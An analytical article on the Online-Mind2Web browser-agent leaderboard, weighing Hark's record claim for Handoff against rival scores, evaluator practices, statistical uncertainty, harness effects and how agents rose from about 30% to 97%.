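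The organisers' submission guideline from June 2025 neither allows nor forbids retries. It calls for one folder per task but sets no limit on how many times an agent can attempt the task. The notes on the current leaderboard don't mention a limit either. Kohli wrote that Careerflow had since produced its own submission guidelines, which may be stricter.

At least some re-runs happen during a review. When Careerflow evaluated the browser agent Blink, its reviewers marked one task for a re-run because the chart the task asked for was just below the visible part of the page. That seems reasonable, since the fault was in the recording. Careerflow also charges $10 per trajectory for "subsequent submissions" after the full set, but doesn't say whether these are runs by a new version of the agent or second tries at failed tasks.

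Retries can raise the score substantially. An agent that completes 90% of tasks on any one attempt and fails at random would complete 270 of the 300 tasks on the first attempt. If the developer reran only the 30 failures and submitted the better recordings, the agent would complete about 27 more, raising its score from 90% to 99%. In reality, an agent often fails the same task again for the same reason, so the gain would be smaller. Any developer can easily find likely failures in advance by running WebJudge before paying for human reviewers.

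Some retries are necessary on live websites, because a site may be down for maintenance or the browser may crash, and neither is much evidence of the agent's ability. A fair rule could allow a new attempt after a technical fault and require the developer to report the retry. Without such a rule, readers depend on the developer to disclose whether a score comes from an agent's first attempts or the best of several.

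### Does it matter that the submitters pay?

Careerflow describes itself as an unbiased third party with "no stake in the outcome". This is plausible in a narrow sense, because the advertised fee is the same whether the agent passes 100 tasks or 300, and Careerflow does not make the agents it judges.

Still, a company that depends on fees from developers has reasons to keep them happy. A developer with a good score is more likely to return and to recommend the service, and Careerflow uses its clients' successes in its advertising. During the Blink review, Careerflow shared a channel with the developer, sent daily reports and suggested ways to improve the agent. This contact helps resolve technical problems with the recordings, but it could also make reviewers more inclined to give a client the benefit of the doubt.

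Company auditors face the same conflict, since the firms they examine also pay them. Unlike those firms, however, developers can't look for a more lenient reviewer, because Careerflow is the only official one for this leaderboard. Careerflow would also lose much of its value to developers if outsiders stopped trusting its verdicts. The donation to Ohio State is a weaker concern, since it gives the organisers an interest in more submissions but not directly in higher scores.

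There is no public evidence that Careerflow has passed runs it should have failed. The best protection against such errors would be to let outsiders repeat the judging. OSU NLP has published human verdicts for each task, adding new files in July, August, September and November 2025. With the matching recordings, anyone could rejudge a random sample of the passes. If 60 sampled passes all proved correct, the true rate of wrong passes would very probably be below 5%. For an agent with 293 passes, up to about 14 could still be wrong, so checking a lead of one or two tasks would mean reviewing nearly all the recordings.

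## What exactly did Handoff score, and how large is its lead?

Handoff completed 293 of the 300 tasks, one more than Navigator n1.5, a browser agent from the company Yutori. Careerflow publishes the organisers' rankings, with human evaluation as the main measure. On 22 November 2026 they had five entries, sorted here by overall score, with the number of failed tasks worked out from it:

| Agent | Developer | Overall | Tasks failed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
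|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | Hark | 97.67% | 7 | 100% | 95.04% | 100% |
| Navigator n1.5 | Yutori | 97.3% | 8 | 100% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Navigator n1 | Yutori | 78.7% | 64 | 90.1% | 76.2% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Google DeepMind | 69.0% | 93 | 77.1% | 71.3% | 55.4% |
| ACT-2 with GPT-5.4 | Enhans | 57.3% | 128 | 81.9% | 54.5% | 35.1% |

The ACT-2 row is probably a mistake. Steel's leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists the same four figures for ACT-1, an Enhans agent from August 2025. A new agent with a newer model would be very unlikely to match its predecessor in every tier. Careerflow also places ACT-2 third, above two agents with higher scores.

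### Which tasks the percentages stand for

Handoff passed every easy and hard task, so all seven of its failures were in the medium tier. That tier seems to have two fewer tasks than the 143 it had when Xue and colleagues released the benchmark in 2025. With seven failures, Handoff's medium-tier score of 95.04% is possible only if the tier has 141 tasks (134 ÷ 141 = 0.9504). With 143 tasks, the score would have been 95.10%.

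The same arithmetic works for the other agents. These are the whole numbers of tasks that reproduce their published percentages:

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 64 of 83 | 102 of 143 | 41 of 74 | 207 |
| Navigator n1 | 73 of 81 | 109 of 143 | 54 of 76 | 236 |
| Navigator n1.5 | 83 of 83 | 136 of 141 | 73 of 76 | 292 |
| Handoff | 83 of 83 | 134 of 141 | 76 of 76 | 293 |

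Gemini's results fit the original difficulty tiers, but Navigator n1's do not, because the organisers replaced 36 tasks on 3 November 2025. OSU NLP had added the file of human verdicts on Gemini at the end of September, and it added the one on Navigator n1 on 18 November. A replacement that is only one step longer can change a task's tier, since a 10-step task is medium and an 11-step task is hard.

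The dataset page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists another ten replacements made by early January. These would have been enough to move two tasks out of the medium tier before Hark ran its evaluation.

The last two rows are partly guesswork. A score of 100% is possible with any number of tasks, so Handoff's results establish the size of only the medium tier, which has 141 tasks. Navigator n1.5's results would also fit 81 easy, 143 medium and 76 hard tasks. If those were the sizes, Navigator and Handoff attempted slightly different sets of tasks. Navigator's total is 292 in both cases.

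Task-level verdicts would confirm the tier sizes and show which seven tasks Handoff failed. The OSU NLP Group publishes such verdicts, but as of March 2026 its newest file dated from November 2025 and predated both leading agents.

### What a lead of one task means

A score on 300 tasks is an estimate of how often an agent would succeed on many more tasks of the same kind. A confidence interval gives the range of long-run success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for scores close to 100%. If *p̂* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of tasks, the 95% interval contains every long-run rate *p* for which

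|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For Handoff, this gives a range of 95.3% to 98.9%, so its long-run failure rate could be anywhere from about one task in 90 to one in 21. The range for Navigator n1.5 is 94.8% to 98.6%, which overlaps almost completely with Handoff's. The true uncertainty is probably a little greater, because the formula treats the tasks as independent but several of them share a website.

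Comparing two separate intervals is crude when both agents have attempted the same or nearly the same tasks. A paired test, such as McNemar's, is more sensitive. It counts only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed, since the rest don't help to tell the agents apart.

Navigator failed three hard tasks that Handoff passed. In the medium tier, Handoff failed seven tasks and Navigator failed five. If Handoff also failed the five medium tasks that Navigator failed, the agents' results differ on only five tasks in the whole benchmark, of which Handoff passed three and Navigator two. If the agents had no failures in common, their results differ on 15 tasks, of which Handoff passed eight and Navigator seven.

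The test then calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. Here that probability is 100%, because three to two and eight to seven are the most even splits possible with an odd number of tosses. The paired test therefore gives no evidence that Handoff is the better agent.

Handoff would have needed to complete at least 298 tasks to show a difference from Navigator at the usual 5% significance threshold. With exactly 298, the difference would have been significant only if Navigator had also failed the two tasks Handoff failed.

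Small differences can also come from chance. An agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail it in the next because the model chose a different action or the site loaded slowly. When Browser Use was improving its own agent, Müller told the coding tool doing the work to avoid small changes, since their effects got lost in the variation between runs. If two agents would each complete 97.5% of such tasks in the long run, with chance deciding every attempt, their scores would still differ by at least one task in about nine out of ten comparisons.

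Handoff did better on the hard tasks and Navigator on the medium ones, which make up nearly half of the benchmark. If a reviewer changed one of Handoff's passes to a failure, the two agents would be tied, and a second such change would put Navigator ahead.

### How Yutori's score rose from 94.5% to 97.3%

Navigator n1.5 gained far more than one task after an outside review. Yutori released the model on 6 May 2026 with a self-evaluated score of 94.5%. It raised the figure to 97.3% on 2 July, after a review by Careerflow and the OSU NLP Group, according to Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026). The benchmark's authors made the final check by hand, according to Yutori's *What's New*.

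The 2.8-point increase is about eight times Handoff's lead of a third of a point. If Yutori had kept its own figure, Handoff would lead by more than three points, or nine to ten tasks.

The model probably stayed the same. Careerflow lists the entry as "n1.5-latest", and in July that name still referred to the 28 April version, according to Yutori's developer page *Navigator n1.5*. Yutori may have rerun the agent for the review, perhaps with a different harness or after some websites had changed. Or the outside reviewers may have watched the same recordings and passed runs that Yutori had failed. Yutori didn't give a reason when it announced the new score.

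If the agent ran again, the increase mostly reflects how much its performance varies. If both groups judged the same recordings, they disagreed about at least eight tasks, and human evaluation is too imprecise to rank agents that are one task apart. It is a little surprising that the outside score was higher, because a developer has reason to be generous to its own agent. Yutori may have been strict, or the outside reviewers may have missed some failures, as the annotators did in the study by Rosset and colleagues.

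The original figure also doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks, since 94.5% of 300 is 283.5. Completing 283 tasks would give 94.3%, and 284 would give 94.7%. A score of 94.5% could arise in at least two ways.

Yutori may have averaged two runs, since 567 successes in 600 attempts is exactly 94.5%. It may instead have left out some tasks. Müller writes that many companies remove tasks they consider impossible before they report a score. Yutori would have had to omit at least seven, since 277 successes in 293 tasks rounds to 94.5%. If it omitted seven, the outside review added 15 successes, some of them on tasks Yutori had not counted. Averaging two runs is the simpler explanation and better fits Yutori's description of the benchmark as 300 tasks, but neither explanation is confirmed.

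A month before Hark announced its record, Yutori wrote that Navigator, with its new score, had "effectively saturated" Online-Mind2Web. This means that the best scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between the systems.

### Why Handoff failed only medium tasks

Handoff completed every hard task but failed seven that took a person only 6 to 10 steps. One would expect most failures in the hard tier, because longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to make a mistake. Older agents followed this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, for example, completed 77.1% of the easy tasks but only 55.4% of the hard ones.

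If every task were equally likely to fail, all seven failures would be medium tasks about once in 200 times. The probability that the first failure is a medium task is 141/300, the probability that the second is too is 140/299, and so on. The product of all seven probabilities is about 0.005.

That figure exaggerates how strange the pattern is. Much of the improbability comes from the lack of failures on easy tasks, but a strong agent should pass those, and Navigator n1.5 also passed them all. If the seven failures were distributed at random among only the 141 medium and 76 hard tasks, all seven would be on medium tasks about once in 22 times. That is still unusual, but luck is a reasonable explanation.

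The perfect score on hard tasks also comes from a fairly small sample of 76. An agent that completes 97% of hard tasks on average would complete all 76 about one time in ten. The result is therefore good evidence that Handoff rarely fails at long tasks, but it doesn't show that Handoff finds them easier than medium ones.

Faults in the tasks, which Müller blamed for Browser Use's few failures, could be another cause. These faults have little to do with task length, since a site that is down makes a seven-step task as impossible as a 14-step one. They can also come in groups, because the benchmark averages about two tasks per website. If one site blocked Handoff, it could account for two or three of the seven failures. The failures would then not be independent, and a cluster in one tier would be less surprising than the calculation suggests.

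Reviewers may also have missed a failure by Handoff on a hard task. The recording of a 20-step task has more screenshots than that of an 8-step task, so a wrong filter or date is easier to overlook. There is no direct evidence of this, and reviewers do catch mistakes in long runs, as they did in Navigator's three hard failures.

Comparing the two agents' failures task by task would help distinguish between these explanations. If Navigator's five medium failures were all among Handoff's seven, the tasks would be the likely problem, because two agents from different companies are unlikely to fail the same five tasks out of 141 by chance. If the failures were all different, the agents' own mistakes or chance would be more plausible.

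### The ranking since August

Handoff was still first on 22 November 2026, more than three months after the announcement, and Navigator n1.5 was still second. Yutori had since released a newer model, but built it to operate whole desktop computers. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) presents the model's results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use beyond the browser. The company still offers n1.5 for browser automation and quotes its 97.3% score, according to Yutori's *Navigator API*. Yutori has little reason to submit another agent to a benchmark on which it could gain at most eight tasks.

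Handoff has the highest score among the ranked agents, but Nanite Foundry has claimed a higher one for its browser agent, Blink. In a post titled *Online Mind2Web*, Nanite Foundry reported on 5 February 2026 that Blink had completed all 300 tasks, six months before Hark wrote of "the top-ever score". Careerflow did the human evaluation and advertises the result in a case study, but Blink is not on the leaderboard that Careerflow displays. The evaluation took place before Careerflow became the official evaluator in July, as Kohli describes, so Blink may never have gone through the current submission process.

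A perfect score, unlike Navigator's, would differ from Handoff's by more than chance can easily explain. Blink would have passed the seven tasks that Handoff failed and failed none that Handoff passed. If each of those seven tasks were equally likely to favour either agent, all seven would favour the same one only once in 64 times. This comparison assumes that both agents attempted the same tasks under the same rules, but Blink's reviewers sent at least one task back for a re-run, and the organisers may have replaced some tasks between February and August.

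## Can Handoff's score be compared with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others?

Of the three big-company scores that Hark compared with Handoff's, only the one for a 2025 Google model comes from the same kind of evaluation. Enterprise DNA (2026) reported that Hark compared its 97.7% with 92.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 84.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Hark also named Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which the usual figure is 69.0%. Different companies ran these agents in different harnesses and used different judges.

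### OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.4

OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 itself and reported the result when it released the model in March 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the model completed 92.8% of the tasks "using screenshot-based observations alone", compared with 70.9% for Agent Mode in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. OpenAI did not disclose the judge, the step limit or the number of attempts per task, and the recordings are not public.

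Neither OpenAI's 92.8% for GPT-5.4 nor its 70.9% for Agent Mode can come from a single run of all 300 tasks. For GPT-5.4, completing 278 tasks would give 92.7%, and 279 would give 93.0%. OpenAI may have averaged three runs, since 835 successes in 900 attempts would give 92.8% and 638 would give 70.9%. Or it may have left out tasks it considered impossible. Both figures would fit a set of 292 tasks, with 271 successes for GPT-5.4 and 207 for Agent Mode. If the eight missing tasks counted as failures, GPT-5.4's score would fall to 90.3%.

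Working from screenshots may also have lowered the model's score, because Handoff can use a page's structure as well as its appearance. When Lu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 control the browser through code, it completed 86.7% of the 300 tasks, according to the benchmark's automatic judge. It did worse in all three difficulty tiers when it had to work from screenshots and choose where to click. In *CUAWright* (2026), a follow-up, the screenshot version scored in the low 80s overall and below 90% in every tier.

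That is roughly ten points below OpenAI's figure for what sounds like the same kind of agent. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI inflated its score, because WebJudge often fails runs that people would pass, and OpenAI may have allowed more steps or more reasoning. In Lu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached about 82% within 50 steps, and another 50 steps added three or four points. Without OpenAI's settings, nobody outside the company can work out how much each difference contributed.

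Other pages have added confusion. In its post on Navigator n1.5, Yutori attributes the 92.8% to the leaderboard's automatic track in one place and calls it an unofficial result in another. A note on Steel's *Online Mind2Web* page refers to OpenAI's "screenshot-based judge", but OpenAI used "screenshot-based" for what the agent saw and never described the judge. Some coverage of Handoff attributed the 92.8% to GPT-5.5, a later model. According to Yutori, there was no reported GPT-5.5 result on the benchmark in May 2026.

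### A customer's test of Claude Opus 4.8

The score for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from an Anthropic customer quoted on the model's product page, *Claude Opus 4.8*. The customer calls it the strongest browser-agent model they have tested, "scoring 84% on Online-Mind2Web". IT Brief New Zealand identifies the speaker as Miguel Gonzalez, a tech lead at Browserbase, the browser company that worked with Microsoft Research on the Universal Verifier.

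Anthropic's launch announcement of 28 May 2026 included the 84% among quotations it introduced as the experiences of early testers, and did not present it as Anthropic's own measurement. The AI software company Vellum points out that the figure is not in the benchmark table of the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model.

According to Yutori, Browserbase used its own automatic judge to score Opus 4.8, and Yutori's chart gives the score as 84.1%. Such a judge could be more lenient or stricter than human reviewers. The Universal Verifier, for example, was much stricter than WebJudge. If Browserbase used a judge like the Universal Verifier, human reviewers might have scored Opus 4.8 well above 84%.

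Browserbase's results also cast doubt on Hark's ranking, which puts GPT-5.4 almost nine points ahead of Opus 4.8. Gonzalez called Opus 4.8's 84% "a meaningful jump" over GPT-5.5, the successor to GPT-5.4. Unless GPT-5.5 was much worse than GPT-5.4 at this test, Browserbase would presumably have scored GPT-5.4 below Opus 4.8 too.

A June 2026 table from Stagehand, Browserbase's toolkit for building browser agents, supports the same conclusion. It lists Opus 4.8 at 83.3%, GPT-5.5 at 76.2% and GPT-5.4 at 42.9%. The table doesn't name a benchmark, so these can't be identified as Online-Mind2Web scores. All three percentages are multiples of 1/42, which suggests a set of 42 tasks. Still, they show that GPT-5.4 can finish far behind Opus 4.8 when the same company tests both.

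### The Gemini score and its two names

Yutori's results table lists the 69.0% score under Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the chart on the same page lists it under Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model Google built on Gemini 2.5 Pro for operating interfaces. The chart is right, since Careerflow's copy of the official rankings also lists the score under Computer Use. Hark, like Yutori's table, used the name Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to VentureBeat.

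This is the best documented of the three scores. Human reviewers judged the runs, and OSU NLP published their verdict on each task. The same model scored 57.3% with WebJudge, almost 12 points lower, according to Steel's leaderboard. Browserbase measured 65.0% using Stagehand. *Training & evaluating browser agents* describes Browserbase's work with Google DeepMind on training and evaluating Gemini models.

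Gemini's human-evaluated score of 69.0% is the right one to compare with Handoff's. The changes to the benchmark are too small to explain the gap of almost 29 points. The organisers replaced 36 tasks after reviewers had judged Gemini, but even if Gemini had failed all 36 and would have passed every replacement, its score would have risen only to 81%.

### ACT-2, or GPT-5.4 in another company's harness

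The entry from the Korean company Enhans could be a better check on GPT-5.4 than OpenAI's own figure. Enhans's agent, ACT-2, controls websites through the DOM and ranked highly on the benchmark in 2025, according to VentureSquare's *Inhans Receives Prime Minister's Award for Contribution to Venture Startup Promotion*. GPT-5.4 did not exist then, so the current entry, "ACT-2 with GPT-5.4", must be a later version.

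The official board lists that version's reported score as 92.7%, which corresponds to 278 tasks. Careerflow's page instead gives 57.3%, the older ACT-1's score, but it ranks the entry third, which fits 92.7% and not 57.3%.

If human reviewers judged ACT-2 and its 92.7% score is correct, Handoff completed 15 more tasks than ACT-2, which uses GPT-5.4. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Even if the two agents had no failures in common, Handoff would have passed 22 of the 29 tasks on which their results differed, and a fair coin would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. This is the best available evidence that Handoff beats a GPT-5.4 agent on the benchmark, but it depends on ACT-2's entry, whose published figures conflict.

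### The scores side by side

In July 2026, Yutori tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model and reported a score of 90.2%. Yutori says it followed the official guidelines, though it sells a competing agent. It probably averages its results, because both this score and its original 94.5% for Navigator n1.5 fit an average of two full runs (for Muse Spark 1.1, 541 successes in 600 attempts).

| Agent | Score | Judge | Public data |
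|---|---|---|---|
| Blink | 100% | Human evaluation by Careerflow | Five example tasks |
| Handoff | 97.7% | Human evaluation | Scores by difficulty tier |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | Not disclosed | Overall score |
| ACT-2 with GPT-5.4 | 92.7% reported, 57.3% on Careerflow's page | Human evaluation, according to Careerflow's page | Conflicting scores |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 90.2% | Yutori, following the official guidelines | Overall score |
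| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1% | Browserbase's own automatic judge | Overall score |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | Human evaluation | Verdict on each task |

Handoff's score is about five points higher than the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 and almost 14 points higher than the one Browserbase reported for Opus 4.8. Leads of that size mean little when the judges differ, because switching from human reviewers to WebJudge lowered Gemini's score by almost 12 points and the score of Yutori's older Navigator n1 by 14. The harness also affects scores, as Lu and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4 showed.

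Hark could have made a much better comparison by recording the competing models on the 300 tasks and paying Careerflow $3,500 per model to judge the results. It already had those models running in its own test environment, where it timed their responses. Readers would still have had to trust Hark to set up its rivals' models well, but the judging would have been the same for all the models.

### Blink's perfect score

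*Online Mind2Web*, Nanite Foundry's February post about Blink, shows five tasks that Blink passed and that agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had reportedly failed. The company did not publish the other 295 results.

Careerflow, which did the human evaluation, gives a fuller account in a later case study. Before labelling began, it found that the positions recorded for Blink's actions didn't line up with the screenshots, and it rebuilt the links between steps and images. Blink's developers could watch the verdicts arrive on a dashboard during the review.

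At least two tasks were not straightforward passes. In one, Blink was asked for the "top buys 2025" but answered from a list of "top buys 2026". A reviewer flagged the mismatch "for the team to decide on". In the case study, "the team" seems to mean Blink's developers, in which case the company may have ruled on its own agent's mistake. Careerflow does not report the decision, but for Blink to get a perfect score, this run or a later one must have been counted as a success.

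Under the benchmark's usual standard, the wrong year counts as a failure. But by February 2026 the website may have replaced its 2025 list with the new one. If so, the task had become impossible, and the right fix was for the organisers to replace it.

The reviewers marked the other doubtful task for a re-run because a chart lay below the visible part of the page. Careerflow writes that Blink had completed the task correctly, but a total that includes the re-run is not a score for 300 first attempts.

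If both tasks counted as failures, Blink would have 298 successes, or 99.3%, and still be five tasks ahead of Handoff. It would need eight failures to fall behind. Careerflow presents the two tasks as examples of edge cases, so there may have been others.

Any perfect score is also open to doubt, because an agent that succeeded on 99% of attempts would complete all 300 tasks in a single run only about one time in 20, and some failures on live websites are outside the agent's control. Retries make a perfect score much easier to reach. In OpenAI's announcement, a customer that used GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association portals reported 95% success on the first attempt and 100% within three. Careerflow does not say how many attempts Blink made at each task.

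### Why Blink is not on the official leaderboard

Blink's absence has no public explanation, and the date of the review does not fully explain it. Careerflow became the official evaluator only in July 2026, as Kohli announced, but the organisers had already accepted human evaluations from other companies. For example, Halluminate evaluated Navigator n1 in November 2025, according to Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025), and that agent is on the leaderboard.

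A plausible explanation is that Nanite Foundry never submitted Blink. Careerflow's case study describes a quick review ahead of a public announcement, but mentions neither a leaderboard submission nor a WebJudge result, which an entry now needs. The organisers could also have rejected the result, but there is no public sign of that.

### Which of Hark's claims holds

Handoff has the highest score on the official human-evaluated leaderboard. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* also ranks Handoff first on the human-evaluated track, even though Handoff overtook Yutori's own agent.

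Hark's claim to "the top-ever score in web use" is too broad. Blink's 100% had been public for six months, and its reviewers came from the company that now judges official entries. Hark could reasonably exclude a result that never reached the leaderboard, but then it should have limited its claim to the leaderboard. Such claims are common in this market. Browser Use, for instance, called its own 97% "The highest score ever" in Müller's *97% on Online-Mind2Web benchmark*.

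"World's Best Web-Browsing AI Agent" goes furthest beyond the evidence. The scores of Handoff and Navigator n1.5 are too close to show which is better, and Hark has not published a test in which the same people judged Handoff and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The benchmark also leaves out most of the logins, payments and messages that a web agent has to handle for a real customer.

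### How Hark's chosen rivals compare with newer models

The models in Hark's comparison were already getting old in August 2026. Opus 4.8 led a prominent ranking of AI models for only about a week before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* (2026). Google had released Gemini 3 Flash and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro by May. But Hark had few scores for newer models to draw on. Yutori's table had no Online-Mind2Web results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3 Flash.

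By December 2026, two Opus models had succeeded Opus 4.8. The more recent, Claude Opus 5.5, roughly matches Claude Fable 5.1 on most tasks and is 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic compares it with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both newer than GPT-5.4. None of these models was on the human-evaluated leaderboard on 22 November. *CUAWright*, from October, used GPT-5.4 for its Online-Mind2Web test, although its other results include GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

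Handoff's first place therefore doesn't indicate how it would perform against the best models of December 2026. Testing them on the same 300 tasks might not show which is better either, because a newer model would have to complete at least 299 for its lead over Handoff to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

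## How did browser agents go from about 30% to about 97% in sixteen months?

The figure of about 30% is for a typical browser agent in April 2025, while the figure of about 97% is for the best agents in summer 2026. The best agent in April 2025, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61.3% of the tasks by human evaluation, and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents that Xue and colleagues tested completed between 28% and 31%. The top agent in April 2025 failed 116 of the 300 tasks, and the top agent in summer 2026 failed seven.

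Better models probably explain most of the improvement. Developers also trained models on websites, let them write code and found ways to stop sites from blocking the agents. Some of the last 15 points or so may come from tuning agents to the benchmark's public tasks, but nobody has published enough evidence to tell how much.

### What went wrong in 2025

More than half of Operator's errors (57.7%) involved filters or sorting. In one task, it had to use the flight-tracking site FlightAware to find United or American flights from London to New York that landed between 8 and 11 pm. Users set the arrival time with a slider, which Operator failed to move to the right place. Another 19.6% were navigation errors, in which the agent strayed from the route the task required. The rest included misunderstandings of the task and unfinished steps, such as filling in a form without submitting it.

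If those shares hold for all 116 failures, filter and sorting errors caused about 67 of them. Without those errors, Operator would have scored about 84%.

Operator did better than most of its rivals because it explored sites and checked its work. Asked to compare two Audi models, it found the comparison tool by searching the page for "Compare" with the browser's find function. This thoroughness made it slow, and it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. A difficult task could last 44 minutes. The weaker agents tended to commit to one approach and get stuck. Three of them relied on a single loose keyword search when asked to find the cheapest Samsung or LG monitor of a certain size and type.

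Longer tasks were much harder for every agent. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks and Operator completed 83.1%, but the six agents' average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard. Most of the later improvement therefore had to come from medium and hard tasks, which took a person at least six steps.

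### The human-evaluated scores since then

| Date | Agent | Success rate | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SeeAct | 30.7% | 208 |
| April 2025 | Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 131 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 116 |
| July 2025 | ACT-1, first version | 45.7% | 163 |
| August 2025 | ACT-1, second version | 57.3% | 128 |
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 93 |
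| November 2025 | Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64 |
| July 2026 | Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | 8 |
| August 2026 | Handoff | 97.7% | 7 |

The largest jump is between Yutori's two Navigator models. Different companies scored the two models, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gain, since Yutori's own earlier figure for Navigator n1.5 was 94.5%.

Scores from other judges also rose, but they don't belong in the same series. Browser Use says it reached 97% in March 2026, using its own automatic judge. That was four months before Navigator n1.5 reached that level on the official human-evaluated track.

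### Stronger models

The 2025 study includes a fairly clean test of how much the model matters. Xue and colleagues ran two models with the same control software and had people judge the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 29.0% of the tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released four months later, completed 56.3%.

Models kept getting better at ordinary clicking and typing. GPT-5.4 reached the low 80s in *CUAWright* while working from screenshots, much as the agents of 2025 did, so most of the rise did not require a new method of control. Developers now also train many of their main models to use computers, and an outsider can't easily separate the effect of that training from the effect of better general reasoning.

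A newer model adds less near the top of the scale. *CUAWright* also lists a run with GPT-5.5 in its own code-writing harness, which scored 89.4%, compared with 88.1% for GPT-5.4. The difference is about four tasks and could be chance.

### The same models in different harnesses

A strong model can still score badly in an unsuitable harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton, tested a range of models in two harnesses in 2025. SeeAct works from screenshots, while Browser-Use controls the browser through an automation library. HAL's page *Online Mind2Web* lists a best result of 42.3%, for GPT-5 in SeeAct. Operator had scored 61.3% months earlier with an older model.

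HAL's pages *SeeAct* and *Browser Use* separate the scores by harness:

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| o3, medium reasoning | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% |

GPT-5 is the best of these models in SeeAct but only fourth in Browser-Use. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models with SeeAct, though GPT-4.1 is an exception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores vary by 28 points across harnesses and grading methods. It scored 28.3% and 38.3% in HAL's two harnesses. In the software that Xue and colleagues used, it scored 47.3% when judged by WebJudge and 56.3% when judged by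 humans.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well model rankings survive a change of harness on each of HAL's nine benchmarks. Their statistic is close to 1 if two harnesses put the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. With many tasks, it comes to roughly

*ρ* = *σ*²(model) / [*σ*²(model) + *σ*²(model × harness)]

The first variance is how much models differ on average across all harnesses. The second is how much a model gains or loses from a particular harness. Online-Mind2Web had the lowest value of the nine, 0.151, while the highest was 0.852. At 0.151, the second variance is more than five times the first.

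The estimate is rough because it comes from 13 models and only two harnesses, and its 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577. It also describes models from 2025, since HAL has stopped adding new ones. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of this benchmark's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing each model in more harnesses would raise it much more.

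The same study found that rankings of complete agents, each a model in a fixed harness, are reliable. The table of human-evaluated scores is therefore better evidence about agents than about the models inside them.

### Training on real and simulated websites

Yutori trained n1, the model behind its first Navigator, specifically for the web. It started from Qwen3-VL, an existing model that reads images and text, and trained it further in three stages.

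In the first stage, the model learned from a large collection of trajectories, including failed ones, which gave it broad knowledge of how websites behave. The second stage used only clean, successful trajectories. The third was reinforcement learning on live and simulated websites.

The reward came from short programs. If the task was to check whether a restaurant had a table next Wednesday, a program read the selected date and time from the page's DOM and compared them with the request. Writing a checker for one site is much easier than building an agent that can use any site. The checker also avoids the errors a language model might make when reading screenshots.

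For each task, the model made 16 attempts, and the training algorithm compared each attempt's reward *r* with those of the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success gets an *A* of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing, so Yutori rejected tasks that were too easy or too hard. It also discounted the reward by 0.5% for each remaining step, which encouraged shorter routes. Success 10 steps later counted for about 95% of its full value, and success 50 steps later for about 78%.

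Many attempts took more than five minutes, so Yutori kept training the model while some attempts were still running. This made training three times faster, but some attempts came from a slightly older version of the model. To correct for this, the algorithm weighted each action by how likely the current model was to choose it relative to the older one. It also capped the weights so that a few unusual actions wouldn't dominate training.

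Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 23 points on Navi-Bench, Yutori's own test on real websites, and by 34 on Westworld, a set of simulated shopping and travel sites. It also cut the average number of steps by 30%. The model improved on the real Google Flights after training only on a simulated copy.

Some of the changes correct the kind of error Operator made. Before this stage, the model looked for rentals in SoHo with the search bar and got results from other parts of Manhattan. Afterwards, it used the neighbourhood filter. In a shopping task, it had moved to place the order without checking that the fastest delivery option was selected. After training, it checked first and chose the faster option.

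These gains don't show how much reinforcement learning added on Online-Mind2Web. Yutori's training tasks used the same kind of checker as Navi-Bench, so a large improvement on Navi-Bench is less surprising than one on an unrelated test. Yutori did not publish an Online-Mind2Web score for the model before reinforcement learning.

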